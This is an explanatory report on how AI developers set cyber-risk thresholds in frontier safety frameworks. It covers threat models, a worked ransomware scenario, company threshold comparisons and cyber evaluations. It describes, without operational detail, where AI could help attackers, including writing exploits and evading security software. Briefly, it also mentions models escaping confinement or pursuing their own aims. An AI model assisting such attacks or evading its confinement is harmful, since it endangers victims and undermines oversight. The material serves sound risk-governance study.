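# Threat models and proportionate decisions in the governance of AI cyber risk

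## What are safety thresholds and cyber threat models?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems, such as large language models, that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. Many can write and analyse computer code, and people can use that skill to break into computers or to protect them. Since 2023, companies that build these models have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link levels of dangerous ability or risk to the protections a model must have before the company releases it or develops it further. Most of these frameworks cover cyberattacks, usually alongside biological and chemical weapons.

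Each of these policies rests on a judgement about how a model's ability could turn into damage. Cybersecurity practitioners usually set out such a judgement as a threat model, an explicit account of who could attack what, by which steps, with what help from AI, and with what harm.

### The "if-then" rule

The basic rule of a framework is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain safeguards must be in place. Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse, such as training the model to refuse some requests, running classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous exchanges), monitoring accounts, or checking who the users are.

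The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers typically first ask whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If it does, they then judge whether safeguards bring the remaining risk low enough for release or further training. The Forum sees timing as the main advantage of this two-step approach, because a company can plan for a danger that does not exist yet without adding safeguards too early or too late.

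The idea came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025. Their contents vary, with nine setting capability thresholds, nine giving conditions for halting a release, and eight giving conditions for halting development.

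### Hazard and risk

The harm an AI model causes depends on more than its capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) borrows a distinction from safety engineering between a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, and risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A model's ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is a hazard. The risk also depends on how many criminals can use the model, how well its safeguards hold, what software the victims run, and how much damage a break-in does. If a company moves a model from an isolated research server to a public website, the hazard stays the same but the risk can rise a great deal.

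The distinction matters in practice for the if-then rule. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer who measures only capability cannot tell how much its safeguards have reduced the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and policymakers can use four types of threshold to decide when to act. One is a compute threshold, which is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. It is easy to check, and more computing power has so far tended to produce more capable models, but not reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms can produce dangerous models with less computing power, while some very large models may have only harmless abilities. It recommends compute thresholds only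 as an initial filter.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which further assessment or safeguards become mandatory. One example would be the ability to find and exploit a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it) in well-protected software. Developers can test for this ability, but the test leaves out much of the setting in which people would later use the model.

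An outcome threshold starts from a harmful event, such as the takeover of a well-defended company network, and from scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause it. Assessors then judge how far the model would make those scenarios achievable. This ties the test to a real harm, but realistic scenarios that together cover the danger are difficult to write.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm, such as an expected loss per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as the more direct approach because it states how much risk would be too much. Aviation regulators already set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have long records of failures from which to estimate it. AI developers have no comparable record. They also face attackers, who intend harm and, unlike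 mechanical faults, can change methods when they meet a new defence.

The general trade-off is that thresholds closer to the harm are harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, and they are the most common type in published frameworks. The Forum represents companies that use them, so its preference should count for little as independent evidence. Measurement is still a real difficulty, however. Murray and colleagues want regulators to be able to define thresholds in terms of expected harm, but they advise against using the exact numbers from their own risk models for decisions at this stage.

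Developers can also combine the types. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests using computing power to pick out models for closer study, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed.

### How security engineers model threats

Threat modelling is much older than frontier AI. Touzet and colleagues treat it as the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary intends to cause harm. An engineer names the attacker, the target, the path between them and the resulting damage, and writes down the assumptions that connect these parts. These assumptions cover the tools, skills and money the attacker needs, and which weaknesses and intentions the analysis includes.

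Analysts can build a threat model by starting with a severe outcome and tracing back the steps that lead to it, often using past cases such as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. They can also start with something a new AI model can do and ask where it could lead. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining both approaches. In either case, analysts look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back today, because AI assistance there can change the result of an attack, while assistance at a step that nearly always succeeds changes little. Developers can also use the bottlenecks to decide which abilities to test and which requests a safeguard should block.

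One of several established tools for threat modeling is the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must take to develop and carry out an attack. The best-known version, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions inside the target. It helps defenders because blocking one step can stop the whole attack.

MITRE ATT&CK is a more detailed public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It separates tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, the methods for achieving them. For example, phishing is one technique for the tactic "Initial Access". Murray and colleagues work with 14 tactics and chose ATT&CK because it can describe both a simple attack in a few steps and a long operation by a state. They caution against treating the tactics as a fixed sequence, since attackers skip, repeat and reorder them.

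STRIDE, a Microsoft framework, sorts threats by type instead of by stage. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one has taken), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers typically go through a system's design part by part and ask which of the six could happen there.

Many analysts describe an attacker's strength, which none of these tools covers, using the operational capacity levels OC1 to OC5. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, developed the levels in a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The table gives the rough upper end of each level.

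| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
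| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels classify operations, so a skilled group's careless mass attack may count as OC2. They also combine money, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. The clearest example is OC3, which groups a disgruntled employee who has inside access with a criminal gang that has none. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, whose operations often stay secret.

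### A ransomware attack on a small firm

Murray and colleagues model nine scenarios, including one in which an OC3 group extorts money from a small business. Suppose the business is an accounting firm with a few dozen employees that exchanges files with its clients through a web application anyone on the internet can reach. The attackers are about ten experienced criminals who have their own servers and malware but start with no access to the firm.

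The group scans the internet for companies that run the application (Reconnaissance, in ATT&CK's terms) and prepares an exploit for a flaw in it (Resource Development). It uses the exploit to enter the firm's server (Initial Access) and runs its own code there (Execution). It then steals passwords, gains administrator rights, maps the network and moves from the server to the machines that hold client records. It copies those records out (Exfiltration) and encrypts the originals (Impact). Finally, it demands two payments, one for the key to unlock the files and one for a promise not to publish them, a tactic known as double extortion. The harm includes any ransom, the days of lost work, the cost of recovery, and whatever the clients suffer if their records leak.

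AI could help at many of these points. A model could pick out vulnerable firms from the scan results, or find the flaw and write the exploit. Once the group is inside, a model could interpret an unfamiliar network, write scripts for moving through it, and alter the malware so that security software doesn't recognise it. After the theft, it could search thousands of documents for the most damaging ones.

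Such help is called uplift, meaning the increase in an attacker's number of attacks, chance of success, choice of targets or damage that comes from using AI. AI can increase one of these without increasing the others. Ten professionals attacking a poorly defended accounting firm probably already know how to exploit a familiar flaw, so help with the exploit may add little. Faster scanning could matter more, because it would let them attack more firms in the same time. For less skilled attackers, help with the exploit might well matter more than faster scanning. Murray and colleagues pair this scenario with one in which the same kind of group attacks a large enterprise, to see whether AI lets such groups succeed against better-defended targets. Across all nine scenarios, their estimates do not consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The estimates are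 tentative, but they give a reason not to assume that either kind of attacker benefits more.

AI increases the harm in this scenario only if several assumptions hold. The group needs access to the model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a company's safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. Murray and colleagues assume full access, so their figures do not account for safeguards that work. The firm must still be running the flawed version of the application when the group attacks. Each necessary step must succeed, since the group gains nothing from a working exploit if the firm's security software then stops the malware. The firm must also have something to lose. Good backups let it restore its files, but they do not remove the threat to publish them. If AI is supposed to increase the harm by enabling more attacks, the group must also have enough people to negotiate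 with the additional victims and collect their money. A developer who doubts the conclusion can dispute any one of these assumptions, which is much harder to do when a model is simply called "dangerous".

Another assumption concerns what the criminals could do without the model. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds compared with a stated alternative, and the result can depend on which alternative is chosen. Murray and colleagues compare a world in which all the attackers in a scenario make full use of AI with one in which AI gives them no significant help. Several developers instead compare a new model with the tools and models already available. If a free model can already scan for vulnerable firms, a new model that does this equally well adds almost no risk by the developers' comparison, although the risk from AI as a whole may be considerable.

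When every company compares its model with the current market, risk can build up through a series of small increases, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten successive releases raised expected losses by 5 per cent over the release before, expected losses would end up about 63 per cent higher, though no single release would have looked serious. Comparing each model with a baseline fixed at a past date would reveal the rise, but a company that holds to such a baseline may have to restrict an ability that its competitors already offer with weaker safeguards.

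### Why cyber is a hard case

Cyber capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve harmful and beneficial purposes. In the example, a model that can find the flaw in the file-sharing application is equally useful to the criminals and to the company that makes the application. The company's engineers can use the model to find the flaw and then release a patch, a corrected version of the code. The technical task is nearly the same for both groups, so a test of how well a model finds flaws also measures its value to defenders.

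Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on timing. While only the attackers know about a flaw, they can use it against every firm that runs the software. Once the maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch, firms that install the patch are protected against that attack. Firms that do not install it remain exposed and may be at greater risk than before, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what the maker corrected. A large online service may update within hours, but an accounting firm without technical staff could take months, during which even a model that can only exploit known flaws is a danger to it.

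The same score on a cyber test can represent different levels of risk in different years. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice, and it advises developers to revise their threat models as the balance between attackers and defenders shifts. An ability becomes less dangerous if software makers use AI to find and fix flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, and more dangerous if AI produces exploits faster than small firms can install patches.

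The same overlap makes it harder to choose safeguards. If a developer makes its model refuse every request to look for flaws, it hinders both the criminal group and the application's own engineers, and the accounting firm may keep running the flawed version until someone finds the problem another way.

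## How do developers derive cyber thresholds from threat models?

To block dangerous cyber help without refusing every request to look for flaws, a company has to decide where dangerous help begins. Developers typically start with threat modelling, working back from a severe outcome to the steps at which attackers now fail. They then define the model ability that would get an attacker past those steps. They usually publish each threshold as a sentence or two.

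### From a severe outcome to a capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The ransomware attack on the accounting firm falls far short of that. If each such attack cost $500,000, it would take 400,000 of them to cause $200 billion in damage. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through its other safety measures and reserves the framework for the worst cases.

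OpenAI tracks a capability area under its framework only if the area meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from frontier AI to the harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure abilities that closely track it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale or cost with tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Some dangers have no threshold because they do not meet the measurability criterion. For example, OpenAI still treats a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as a complete cyberattack, as a subject for research because the threat models and tests for it are immature.

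The next step is to write scenarios of how the harm could occur. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to draw on expert surveys, workshops and industry records such as Mandiant's M-Trends report, which uses data from incident investigations to describe current attacks. It also suggests tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident stage by stage, to find where AI would make a difference.

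Suppose the severe outcome a developer chooses is an attack that disables thousands of companies at once through a malicious update to software they all use. The attackers have to break into the software maker, reach the system that builds its updates, write malware that works on many different networks, and keep it hidden until enough companies have installed it. Many criminals can already write a convincing phishing email to one of the maker's employees, so a model that writes one changes little. Far fewer can find an unknown flaw in a well-protected software company's systems, or write malware that works reliably on thousands of unfamiliar networks. If the attackers need both, a model that can do only one leaves the other barrier in place. The developer would then set its threshold for this scenario at the ability to do both for people who could not. A cautious developer would start preparing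 safeguards when its model could do one.

The Forum lists five tasks that can show whether a model is removing such barriers: planning an attack, finding a zero-day exploit, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. For each task, the developer asks whether the model performs significantly better than other available resources. The Forum does not expect any single test result to answer this question.

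### Google DeepMind's capability levels and Meta's outcomes

Google DeepMind and Meta both reason from harmful scenarios but publish different parts of their reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow them. It also sets an "alert threshold" below each level to warn staff that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment.

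Google DeepMind has one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition does not specify an ability, an attacker or a target. The Forum classes it as a capability threshold, but it reads more like a risk threshold without a number. The company's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is somewhat more specific because it refers to attackers with low to medium resources and to a set of reference scenarios. The company has also developed scenarios for cyber, which its staff can use to judge what counts as "sufficient". An outside researcher with the same test results but without the scenarios could not check that judgement.

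Meta uses harmful outcomes as its thresholds. According to its framework, as quoted by METR, the company identifies threat scenarios that could produce a catastrophic outcome and asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry them out. One of its cyber outcomes is the fully automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as installing every patch and using multi-factor authentication (a login that requires more than a password). An outside laboratory could build such a network and test whether a model can break in.

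Meta's more precise wording could exclude some serious attacks. An attack on a power station that runs old, unpatched equipment could do enormous damage without resembling the takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Google DeepMind's broad wording would cover it, if someone inside the company thought of it. Because Meta also uses the word "uniquely", a model that could carry out a scenario would not reach the critical level if attackers could already do the same with ordinary tools.

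### The cyber thresholds of six companies

The table compares the cyber thresholds of six large developers. The entries for OpenAI follow its own text of April 2025, and those for Google DeepMind follow its own text of April 2026. For Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the table uses the Frontier Model Forum's reproduction of the thresholds in force in January 2026. The consequences of crossing those thresholds come from the policies METR quoted in December 2025. "Open" marks a point that the threshold does not specify.

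| Threshold | Attacker | Target | Autonomy | Harm | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Open | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or any with operationally relevant flaws | Model automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | A larger volume of existing kinds of attack | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone who can state a goal | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets generally | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal | Catastrophe, for example from the hacking of military or industrial systems | Halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
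| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Open | Open | Open | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Stronger security; approved safety case before external release |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Open | Open | Model enhances or automates attacks | Sophisticated, destructive attacks | Stronger protections, under the policy's general rule |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Open | Corporate network with best-practice protection | Automated from start to finish | Takeover of the network | Halt to development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
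| Meta, Cyber 2 | Open | Popular, current software that follows best practice | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation | Attacks through critical zero-days before defenders can patch | As for Cyber 1 |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Open | Individuals and companies | Open | Widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | As for Cyber 1 |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Model assists a person | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Risk level informs choice of mitigations and deployment |
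| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or expert with ample resources | Hardened targets, for the expert | Model assists a person | Exploitation of major flaws, or novel and effective attacks | As for High |
| Amazon | Moderate skill, about undergraduate level | Systems with new, high-value flaws | Person uses the model to automate exploits | Severe risk to public safety | Development team applies safeguards |

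The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a world without generative AI. Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide, which leaves its threshold open to risk creep. When Google DeepMind later decides whether to release a model, however, its staff may consider similar public models with weaker protections.

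Google DeepMind kept the same wording for its cyber threshold between the September 2025 and 2026 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, but it raised the recommended security for a model that reaches the threshold. The 2025 version recommended level 2 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The 2026 version recommends "level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The company also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe. These cover weapons such as biological ones and certain risks from the models themselves, but so far not cyber. A model that could cause serious but less than catastrophic cyber harm therefore triggers no formal step, although Google DeepMind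 (2025) states that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches any critical level.

### Before release or during development

OpenAI requires safeguards at different times for its two thresholds. High covers models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk before it deploys such a model. Critical covers models that create a threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing such a model, whether or not it plans to release it.

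The deadline is earlier because a sufficiently capable model could do harm before any customer uses it. Someone could steal its weights, or the model could break out of the systems that confine it. OpenAI lists attacks on its own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical model. Even at the High level, the company must secure the model during development. Before using the model widely inside the company, it must also protect against the model acting on aims of its own.

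When OpenAI published the rule in April 2025, it had not specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and it committed to halt further development until it did. This gives the company a strong reason to specify them early, but outsiders could not know in advance what would end a halt. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

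OpenAI's limit on releasing "Critical" models is also not absolute. The company had earlier promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, with the 2025 revision, OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold, which it still described in terms very similar to the 2025 definition.

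OpenAI also sets cyber thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements and which sorts models into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat most of the wording of High and Critical, though Tier 2 adds that it concerns uplift to "small organizations". However, the harm this framework addresses starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds closely from the harm, such a large change in the harm would probably have changed the thresholds too. The company may simply have wanted one set of tests for both documents, which would be sensible, but the overlap suggests that the figures for severe harm have little effect on the wording.

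### Non-expert uplift and autonomous attacks

Despite their differences, most of these thresholds are versions of two ideas that the Frontier Model Forum describes as an emerging consensus. The first concerns models that significantly help people with limited cyber expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, which matters because it increases the number of people who can attack. The second concerns AI systems that can carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Such systems matter because they can work continuously against many targets, while human operators can handle only a few at once.

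OpenAI's High threshold may not cover a model that makes experienced attackers many times faster but still needs them to direct it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, raises this objection and calls the threshold vague. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by automating" them. A model that greatly speeds up experts could qualify if automation is only one example of how to remove bottlenecks, but not if automation is required. The commentary also considers the Critical threshold extremely high.

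"Significant" uplift is hard to define even when everyone agrees on how much a model improves attackers' chances of success. In an invented example, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent and an expert group's from 40 to 60 per cent. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the group's by only half. But if novices make 10,000 attempts and each success costs the victim $50,000, the added damage is $4.5 million. If expert groups make 50 attempts and each success costs $20 million, the added damage is $200 million. An assessor therefore has to know how many attackers there are and how much damage they can do before calling an uplift significant. The Forum acknowledges that companies now make this judgement case by case, which makes their results hard to compare.

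The word "hardened" poses a similar problem. One network may have every patch installed but nobody watching for intruders, while another has an excellent security team but several outdated servers. People could reasonably call either one hardened, and a model might break into one but fail against the other. The Forum finds limited agreement on what counts as best practice. The standard also rises as defences improve, so a model could drop below the threshold while remaining dangerous to small firms that have not kept up.

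Developers give little attention to highly skilled groups, including those that work for states, when they set thresholds. The Forum says these groups may gain less immediate value from AI and may be more attentive to international norms, but it accepts that they could also cause the greatest harm. The first argument is weak on present evidence, since the estimates of Murray and colleagues did not consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. A more practical explanation is that developers know less about what state groups can already do, so they cannot easily tell how much a model adds. Microsoft is an exception, because its Critical level explicitly includes a model that enables an expert, well-resourced attacker to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets.

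The omission affects security as well as release. Google DeepMind recognises that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it recommends security aimed mainly at insiders and non-state groups. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, and it argues that stronger security would slow innovation. Whether this recommendation is reasonable depends on how quickly defenders could respond. A state that had stolen the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model in secret, so defenders might not know they needed to adapt.

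Small increases in harm can also add up. A model that makes each ransomware attack slightly cheaper may greatly increase total losses if thousands of criminals use it, even though it enables no single catastrophe. The Forum leaves open how a threshold should treat this cumulative uplift. OpenAI's High threshold partly addresses it, because the danger associated with that threshold is a large rise in the volume of existing attacks. OpenAI's legal framework, however, uses the damage from a single incident as its numerical example, a measure that would miss thousands of unrelated attacks on small firms.

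One response is that developers have time to react. The commentary on OpenAI's framework argues that people will probably misuse a model on a small scale first, and that a company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers. This is a fair argument for such models if the company notices the misuse. It fails for models that anyone can download, and withdrawing a model does not remove the exploits that attackers have already made with it.

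### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how far these frameworks bind the companies that write them. The researchers work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and published each score with supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study covers all the risks in the frameworks, so its scores are not specific to cyber.

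Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
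| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification and risk analysis are the areas most closely related to deriving thresholds, and they have the lowest median and maximum scores. In identification, most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. They concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. As a result, they may consider a new method of cyberattack only if it fits an existing scenario.

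In one analysis, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues would like each company to state a maximum acceptable risk and pair a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For example, a company might commit to blocking a certain share of real attack requests with its classifiers if its model completes a certain share of simulated network attacks. The company would then use a risk model to explain why that level of blocking keeps the remaining risk below its stated maximum.

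Companies cannot solve the problem in analysis merely by copying one another. A company that adopted its competitors' best practices could reach only 39 per cent in analysis, possibly because the necessary methods are still in development. It could reach 75 per cent in governance, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries already offer good models.

These scores depend on the criteria, which come from earlier work led by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos. Aviation has also had decades to build up practices that AI companies are only starting to develop. Stelling and colleagues add that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments exist and not how good they are, and that a company's conduct may be better or worse than its policy. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company behaves dangerously, but better evidence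 that an outsider could not predict from the policy what the company would do.

### Why developers leave room for judgement

Developers give several reasons for keeping their thresholds flexible. Microsoft's policy, as quoted by METR, prefers qualitative thresholds because they suit different models and contexts while the risks are still poorly understood. For much the same reason, Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. It also argues that it cannot always know in advance which safeguards will suit models more capable than today's, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI bases its decisions on all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are. xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but they can give false confidence if the test no longer represents what attackers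 do.

These are good reasons to use judgement when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. They are less persuasive as reasons for leaving the attacker and the target out of the threshold, since Amazon describes the attacker's skill and Meta describes the target network. A company could also publish a summary of its scenarios without revealing anything useful to criminals. Companies currently do much of the checking internally. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 version, welcomes several changes but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

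Judgement can make a policy stricter or looser. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. Under its own policy, Google DeepMind may accept lower security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

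## How do cyber tests show whether a threshold has been reached?

Developers rely heavily on tests of what a model can do to judge whether it has reached a threshold, and each test covers only part of a threat model. If a model breaks into a practice server, the test shows that it has a skill an attacker would need, but not whether real attackers lack that skill, whether they could get the model to use it for them, or how much damage would follow.

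The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF. The model receives a description of a target system and tools such as a command line, and must break in to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A vulnerability benchmark is a set of tasks built around software flaws. Two examples are CVE-Bench, which OpenAI cites in its model reports, and CyberGym, which Anthropic cites. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. In expert red-teaming, security specialists probe a model using any method they think might reveal a danger. In a controlled trial, or uplift study, researchers typically assign people at random to work with or without the model and compare how well they do. Meta's test suite *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) included such a trial.

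| Evidence | What it measures | Part of the threat model it informs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Single skills, such as attacking a web application | Whether one step still holds attackers back | The tester supplies the goal, and the model may have seen a solution in training |
| Vulnerability benchmarks | Finding or exploiting software flaws | How attackers get in; zero-day thresholds | A working exploit is only one part of an attack |
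| Cyber ranges | Planning and completing a chain of steps | Thresholds for autonomous attacks | Usually no defenders |
| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get out of the model | Attack paths nobody had listed; strength of safeguards | Results depend on the specialists and are hard to compare |
| Controlled trials | How much better people do with the model than with other tools | Uplift for a particular kind of attacker | Volunteers may differ from criminals |

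Only the controlled trial measures uplift directly. The automated tests measure the model alone, so an evaluator who uses them to judge uplift has to assume what attackers could do without the model. This is awkward for developers, since most of their frameworks include a threshold for how much a model helps non-experts. Automated tests are popular because a computer can grade them and repeat them on every new model.

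The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test at three points: before adding safeguards, to find the model's maximum ability; after adding them, to see how much they help; and close to release. Testers give the model hacking tools and software that lets it plan and retry, but they have no standard way of doing this, so two companies could get different scores from the same model.

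### How Google DeepMind matched tests to attacks

A developer can choose its tests by finding out where real attackers spend the most effort. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind did this. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. These included the use of Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. They added records of major incidents and of break-ins that Mandiant had investigated.

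From this material they picked types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They settled on seven:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept other people's communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people open

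To find the bottlenecks, the researchers studied Mandiant's accounts of how attacks unfolded. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each stage, an expert estimated the days of work and money a typical Google security expert would need without AI. A second expert checked or separately estimated every case. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and they called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

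Weaponisation, the stage at which attackers prepare their malware and exploits, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for about 36 per cent of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for about 19 per cent. Installing the malware on the victim's machines accounted for only 3 per cent. Some of the averages are sensitive to outliers. The attackers' final actions inside the target cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

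The method also assumes a skilled attacker. Installing malware might take a Google expert an hour but stop a novice entirely. To set a threshold for non-expert uplift, a developer would need to repeat the survey assuming a much less skilled attacker.

The researchers then took 50 unpublished tasks from Pattern Labs, a testing company, and matched each to at least one bottleneck. Some tasks required the model to find and exploit a flaw, and others required it to avoid security software or work through a simulated network. The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

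The model did best at avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, with a success rate of 40 per cent. The rate was 30 per cent for malware development, 11 per cent for reconnaissance and 6 per cent for exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often made small errors in commands or kept retrying slight variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also warned that evaluators had paid most attention to exploitation and too little to evasion, where the model was strongest.

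These scores describe one model in early 2025 and are no guide to the models of 2026. The method is still useful, but its last step is incomplete. The researchers propose a "cost differential score" for how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, but they mostly report success rates. A model that completes 30 per cent of malware tasks could save an expert weeks of work, or very little time if the expert has to check every failed attempt. Estimating the resulting losses would also require a separate model of how attackers use the time they save.

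### Time horizons

Much of the public evidence for 2026 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested frontier models since 2023. It has a suite of 96 narrow tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) or web exploitation. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually require more than ten years of security experience.

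No model could complete any of the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

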